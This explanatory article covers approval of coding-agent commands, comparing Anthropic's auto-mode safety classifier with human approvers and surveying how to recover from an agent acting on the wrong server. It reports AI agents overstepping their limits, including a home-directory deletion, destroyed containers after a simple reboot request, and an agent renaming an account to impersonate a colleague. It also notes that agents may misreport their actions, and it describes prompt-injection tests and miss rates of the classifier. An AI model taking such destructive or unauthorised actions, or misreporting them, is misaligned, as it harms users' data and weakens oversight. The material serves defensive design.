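Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

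The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier approved** | 6 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, but it would have interrupted people all day.

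The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline, called approval fatigue, explains only part of the result, since they approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something they can judge. Part of the difference may be that plans give people more to disagree with.

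A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that approval by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the whole task more loosely instead of approving each command.

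### Do the results hold outside the experiment?

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because an agent that interrupts people less is a better product. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic published the comparison, which favours its own classifier. Anthropic also cites outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried the classifier on synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

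These tests are reassuring about attackers but less so about accidentally confusing one server with another. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, mainly of the prompt injection results.

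The testers also weren't working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Someone asked to approve a deletion on their own server might read the request more carefully. Anthropic's best answer is a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review. A model then graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

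These figures come from people doing real work, but not from an experiment. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Even so, the classifier caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and working in their own code probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

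A bigger problem for wrong-target errors is that the test commands were clearly dangerous from their text. A deletion on the wrong host can look like an ordinary deletion, so the 89% doesn't show how often the classifier would catch one. The March article reports tests on other kinds of action:

| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by its own employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
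| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The middle row is the most relevant here, but it rests on about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the branch's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate of 81% in a stress test with deliberately ambiguous targets. Anthropic has since changed the classifier and the model behind it, so the current rates may be lower.

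The company doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review important production changes themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people clicking through a stream of requests, not an engineer examining one production change.

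A sensible arrangement is to let the classifier review most commands and have a person approve a few kinds. Claude Code supports this with "ask" rules, which prompt a person for approval of matching commands even in auto mode. It also returns to asking a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, though nobody may be available to answer during an unattended run.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't deploy until I've looked", the classifier blocks deployments until that person lifts the limit. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long history. A "deny" rule stays in force when that happens. Narrow credentials protect production even when the person and the classifier both approve the wrong command.

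### What a useful request contains

If people are to review only a few requests, each request has to include enough information for them to judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asked for similar information, including the reason for the command, its expected result and common ways it could fail, such as running in the wrong directory.

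Here is a bare request in the style of Claude Code's, invented for the purpose:

```
Clear old backups
rm -r /srv/app/backups
This command requires approval
```

The person can't tell from this which server is about to lose its backups, how many there are, or whether anyone could get them back. A better version, also invented, would look like this:

```
Task:      Free disk space on staging by clearing old backups
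Host:      db1.staging.example.com
Evidence:  "hostname -f" printed this name 10 seconds ago, and it
           matches the staging entry in the company's server list
Effect:    Deletes /srv/app/backups and all 14 backups in it (212 GB),
           including last night's
Way back:  rm has no undo. The archive server holds copies of 13
           backups, but not last night's
Command:   [ "$(hostname -f)" = "db1.staging.example.com" ] &&
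           rm -r /srv/app/backups
```

The host is correct, but the longer request shows another mistake that the bare request would not have shown. The user wanted to clear old backups, and the command would also delete the only copy of the newest one. The user can answer "No" and add a comment such as "keep last night's", which Claude Code passes to the agent as the reason for the refusal.

If the session moves to another host before the person answers, the comparison in the command still prevents the deletion. The list of backups can also go out of date, so after a long wait the harness should recount the files before running the command.

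An agent that wrongly believes it is on staging will write "staging" in the host line of the approval request, and the person will then approve the command based on the wrong host name. Anthropic removes the agent's descriptions of its commands from what the classifier reads, but people still see them. The harness should therefore run the identity check itself and copy the output into the request unedited. The agent can still explain the task, since the person knows what they asked for and can correct the explanation.

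Gathering this information takes several harmless commands, and reading it takes longer than pressing a key. Doing this for every command would bring back the fatigue that auto mode is meant to avoid, but it makes sense for deletions, database changes and anything else on production that the user couldn't easily fix.

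## Undoing what was done on the wrong host

An agent can still act on the wrong host if every check fails or nobody runs one. Suppose an agent runs `rm -r /srv/app/backups` to free space on what it believes is staging, and then `hostname -f` prints `db1.prod.example.com`. Production has lost its backups, and staging's disk is still full. How much the owner can recover depends partly on what the agent does next.

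Agents often handle recovery badly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model trace the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but nothing done in response removed the wrong state. The sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so agents' overall record must be better than that.

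### The first steps after discovery

The cases so far suggest this order:

1. Stop changing things. The agent interrupts its own deletion if it is still running, cancels queued commands and halts its subagents.
2. Establish which host changed and how, using commands that only read.
3. Save the record of the session somewhere other than the damaged host.
4. Tell the host's owner, who may not be the person who set the task.
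5. Repair only with a known way back, which means copying the current state first, even if it is damaged.

Stopping also means pausing ordinary work on the same disk, because deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry, and the contents can survive until the system reuses the space. Stopping preserves whatever is left, but there may be nothing left to recover. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex describes leaving the affected part of a project alone for fear of making recovery harder. The user searched Git's records, the editor's history and the disk, but found nothing useful and had no backup.

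To find out what changed, the agent should open a new session and specify the host explicitly. `rm` doesn't list what it deleted, so the agent has to look for a list elsewhere, such as in the backup program's catalogue or the output of an earlier `ls`. It should also suspect every command it has run since it last confirmed the host name, not only the one that exposed the mistake, because sessions in the Cursor reports switched to another machine and back within a few calls.

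The record should come from the harness, because a model may misreport what it did. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend a log that the agent can't modify. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so later edits or deletions can be detected. They tested their design on 240 simulated runs, half with deliberate faults. Their full records identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They chose the faults themselves, and many, such as an instruction lost when the harness shortened the conversation, would not appear in a list of tool calls.

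A wrong-host deletion appears in such a list, but as `rm -r /srv/app/backups` with no host. The harness should therefore log the full host name, user, directory and time with every command. By default, Codex keeps its session transcripts in a folder under the user's home directory, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting*, so if the agent runs on the damaged host, somebody should copy the transcript elsewhere before any repair starts. OpenAI advises users to check logs for sensitive information before sharing them.

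The owner may know about things the agent can't see. Railway, for example, had off-site copies of PocketOS's database when PocketOS believed its backups were gone. The owner may also have to stop a scheduled job. If an archive server copies production's files every night and deletes whatever production no longer has, the next run will delete the lost files from the archive too. A useful message to the owner gives the host, the command, the time and what is known to be missing, and an explanation of why the agent ran the command can come later.

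### Clean-up by the agent that made the mistake

An agent that has just discovered its mistake still has the session, the permissions and most of the assumptions that led to it. If it tries to fix the mistake immediately, its next command can do more harm than the first.

Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a directory named `~`. The directory was harmless, but Claude Code later tried to remove it by running `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks. The shell expands an unquoted `~` to the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

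In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that Codex only had to restart a server, but ran random scripts and destroyed containers and systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux server's services. The user puts the cost at more than $10,000. This is one user's account, and a title alone can't establish how a restart led to that damage.

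Trying again from an earlier point doesn't necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues' annotator placed the fault in 56 of their 95 runs in a plan or policy that the agent would follow again after a restore. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate graphical programs and have to return them to an earlier state. It warns that agents with weak recovery skills may drift further from that state and complete fewer tasks. It counts a recovery as successful only if the same later actions produce the same outcomes as they would have from the original state, so a screen that looks right is not enough.

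Automatic undo can go wrong in the same way. A Cursor user reported in *Remote-SSH reconnect triggers mass Undo Create Diff* that reconnecting to a remote machine had deleted many files from its disk. Someone replied that this wasn't intended. *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects* reports similar deletions on an earlier version, including after someone restored a checkpoint. The user who wrote it suspects that Cursor compared the files with an outdated or empty snapshot and removed whatever the snapshot lacked.

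The agent has an exact record of what it ran, and most of that information is useful without any further changes to the host. The agent can search for surviving copies, list what depends on the missing files and draft the repair, with the expected result of each command. A person, or a fresh agent that starts from the evidence, can then review the draft. There is also a reasonable case for letting the agent act at once, especially if customers can't use the service. For outages that can't wait for review, the owner should decide in advance which emergency steps the agent may take, such as switching to a standby server.

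### Why rewinding the conversation isn't enough

Many coding agents let a user return to an earlier point in the conversation. This removes the later messages from the text the model reads, but it doesn't reverse changes on the machine. Removing the message that contains `rm -r /srv/app/backups` doesn't bring back the backups. Shah and Kathrotia point out that returning to an earlier point doesn't undo a file write or a request that has already been sent.

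In one run that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Deleting those turns would have let the agent start again, but the false name would have remained in the company's records.

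The rewound agent may also have lost the only evidence of what it did. If its context ends just before the deletion, it has no reason to tell anyone that the backups are missing. It may also repeat actions that have already taken effect, such as payments. Services often guard against duplicates by giving each request an identifier and ignoring the second copy. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request anew each time, so the retry may differ enough to get past this check. An agent that resumes may also use one user approval several times. Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting each approval's uses in a store outside the conversation, which rewinding doesn't reset.

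A rewind can be incomplete even on the model's side. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments by Zhang and Yang on the working memory that a model's server keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. In 25 of 63 cases, traces of an abandoned attempt in this memory changed a later decision, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the memory fixed every case.

### How AgentRewind restores the files and the context together

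Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that returns the agent and its files to the same moment. It sits between the agent and its environment and works like this:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint. This contains the model's context and a record of the changes to files in the workspace, the directory tree where the agent works.
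2. It writes a short description of what happened between each checkpoint and the next, including the model's output, its tool calls and the files that changed.
3. When the agent concludes that it can't get any further, it reads these descriptions and chooses a checkpoint to return to.
4. The agent writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
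5. AgentRewind stops the current run and restores the workspace. It reverses later edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones.
6. It restores the context from its log, without running the earlier commands again, and adds the notes from all failed attempts.
7. The agent continues from there.

The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program told the agent only the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. They also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, with these results for GPT-5.4:

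| Version | Tasks completed | Average progress through the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| No rewinding, agent just carries on | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| No notes from failed attempts | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | 63.5% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files did worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent's context then describes files that have since changed. The notes matter too, because without them an agent can repeat the mistake from the same starting point.

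A repair that seems to work may not restore the original files. In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a Python library that reads astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files untouched. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent later made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the program ran, which restored the original files and kept the finished repairs to the library. It then met all ten requirements.

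A third version of the agent reset everything to its starting state after each failure. It recovered the test files every time but lost its repairs too, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. A full server restore likewise discards legitimate changes made since the backup.

The order of repairs can also matter. In another task, the agent had to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and recover colleagues' lost work from commits that no branch pointed to. Removing the passwords first would have permanently destroyed those commits. On a damaged server, deleting temporary files or restarting services may likewise destroy something the recovery needs.

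Rewinding helped less once an agent was badly stuck. The researchers retried 50 failed runs, each from the same state, and 30% recovered with AgentRewind, compared with 8% when the agent carried on as before.

These are good results, but they concern files in a workspace that AgentRewind was already recording. AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to the state of outside programs. It also relies on an external check to reveal that the agent is stuck. A deletion on the wrong host returns exit code zero, so an agent might not rewind until somebody notices that staging's disk is still full.

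### Compensating actions

When no saved state covers an effect, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. It leaves the system in an acceptable state, but not necessarily the original one. For example, cancelling a flight booking offsets it, but the airline may keep a fee.

An agent usually compensates for several actions in reverse order, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. STRATUS, a system for repairing faults, takes this approach. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS divides a repair into limited transactions. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions carried out, with the newest on top. A score for the fault's severity determines whether the transaction stands or the undo agent reverses it.

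*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives the recovery decision to ordinary software instead of the model. The software logs the agent's actions and, when a run fails, calls the compensating action for each one. Developers can pair actions with compensating actions in advance, or a language model can look for the pairs. Telling an agent in its prompt how to recover also improved results in several cases, but recovery then depends on the model remembering and following the instructions.

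Some actions, such as the paper's example of printing, have no partner action that undoes them. Refusing all of them would block a lot of normal work, so RAC doesn't treat a missing partner as an error. Its designers leave open whether a person should decide in these cases.

In both designs, a compensating command can also run on the wrong host if it doesn't name its target. Suppose an agent stops a service on production by mistake, notices, logs in to staging and calls "undo". The software may start the service on staging, where it was never stopped, and report success. Each entry in the stack should include the full host name, and the undo should check that name in the same command that makes the change.

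### A file, a setting and a message

Kang and colleagues' own system estimates whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed and gives each description a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how reliable it is. The score then depends on the kind of action:

- An exact reversal exists: *w*
- A reversal exists only under a certain condition: *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0
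- Another action can compensate with some loss: *w* × (1 − loss)
- The action uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system: 0

A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. With the setting the researchers tested, POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

In this invented example, an agent has three jobs on staging: delete an outdated file, `/srv/app/config/limits.yml`, lower the load balancer's connection limit from 500 to 50 for a test, and email the testers that the service will be unavailable. The load balancer is a separate machine that distributes incoming traffic. But the session is on production, where the settings point to production's load balancer and a customer mailing list.

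Deleting the file is reversible only if a copy exists, so it scores 0.95, its weight, if there is one and 0 otherwise. Setting the limit back compensates for changing it. This action has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 for refused connections, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The email scores 0 because it has an effect outside the system, and the three actions taken together also score 0.

After the mistake, each action needs different treatment:

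| Action on production | Repair | What the repair can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted `limits.yml` | Restore production's own copy | Errors while the file was missing |
| Cut the connection limit to 50 | Set it back to 500 | Connections refused in the meantime |
| Emailed the customers | Send a correction | Customers who have already read the first email |

The limit should be fixed first because customers are being turned away. It should go back to 500 only if someone recorded that as the old value and the limit is still 50. If a colleague has already noticed the problem and set it to 300, an automatic undo would overwrite that decision. The file needs a similar check because someone may have written a new one. The correction email should wait until the owner has confirmed what customers need to know, because a second mistaken email could not be recalled either.

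AgentRewind could restore only the file, and only if it was recording that directory on production. If it then returned the agent to a point before the email, the agent might send it again. The note about the failed attempt should therefore list the actions that have not been undone.

A POLAR-style check could have stopped the email and, if production had no copy of the file, the deletion. But in customer-service simulations, POLAR improved the average result in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It helped smaller models with airline bookings and often made stronger models worse. The simulations did not include servers. If a harness had staging recorded as the current host, it might also look for a copy of `limits.yml` there, find one and approve the deletion on production.

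### A snapshot of the wrong machine

That last failure is specific to wrong-host errors. When an agent makes an ordinary mistake on staging, somebody can restore the machine from the snapshot that a careful harness took beforehand. When the command reaches production instead, the staging snapshot can't repair the damage, because the choice of what to snapshot rested on the same mistaken belief that the command would run on staging.

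Using that snapshot anyway could make things worse, because restoring staging's files onto production would replace customers' data with test data. GitLab could restore production from staging in 2017 only because its staging server held a recent copy of production's data. Before restoring anything, someone has to confirm both which host the copy came from and which host will receive it.

AgentRewind has the same limitation if the agent logs in to another machine by SSH. Its checkpoints cover the workspace where the agent was working, so rewinding would restore that workspace but would not undo a deletion on the remote server. A harness could still use the checkpoints to detect the mistake automatically. If an agent has just deleted a directory that should be in its workspace and the next checkpoint shows no change, the command probably ran on another machine.

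A better precaution goes wherever the command goes. Instead of deleting the backups, the agent can rename their directory:

```
mv /srv/app/backups /srv/app/backups.removed-0412
```

Renaming the directory instead of deleting it works on any host, and the agent can undo it by renaming the directory back on the same host. The new name must not already be in use, or `mv` may put the directory inside an existing directory with that name. Renaming doesn't free the disk space that the task was meant to free, so the agent still has to delete the directory later, after it has had a chance to confirm the host and see whether anything has stopped working.

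*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes building undo into the shell. Its design lets each command change files directly but saves the old versions first, so a user can undo one command long after running it. The old versions take up space until the user or the system discards them. The paper also notes that undoing one command can conflict with later ones. If one command installs a package and the next installs another that needs it, undoing only the first leaves the second package broken.

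NaSh is a design without experiments, and it covers only one machine. It blocks network access unless the user allows it. If the user allows an SSH login, commands on the other machine don't have this protection unless someone has set it up there too.

### What every reachable host needs beforehand

An agent can't predict which host it will act on by mistake, so the preparation has to cover every host it could reach by accident, including the user's own computer, where Strojniak's subagent ended up.

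Each of these hosts needs backups on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent. At least one copy should be stored where the agent's credentials can't change it, since PocketOS's backups disappeared along with the volume that held them. Settings outside the host's disk, such as load balancer limits, need a record of their earlier values. The host should send its command log to another machine, and it needs a named owner whom the agent or its user can contact. Where possible, deletions should take effect only after a delay.

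A forgotten test server may not be worth this much preparation. If it isn't, it is simpler to remove the agent's access to it. Least privilege thus also leaves fewer machines to prepare.

Backups also have to work, and GitLab's failed without anyone noticing. More recently, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported on 14 October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. According to Örn's (2026) summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server and that many hundreds of days' work had been lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that point.

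According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 later investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. The case is therefore not evidence about AI agents, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone confused two servers. But the backup would have mattered just as much if an agent had deleted the season. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but their earlier editing was lost and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

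After a restore, someone also has to check that the host works. Stack Overflow's *A Reboot Is Still a Deployment* (2026) proposes testing a restarted server by having it complete one real job, using the right data, and leave a result that someone can read. A running service isn't enough, because a restart can also load a different kernel version, reconnect disks and start programs in an untested order. The same test suits a server after a wrong-host repair. The recovered backups may still be unusable even if the backup program is running and `/srv/app/backups` exists again, so someone should restore one of them to a separate test machine and read the data.
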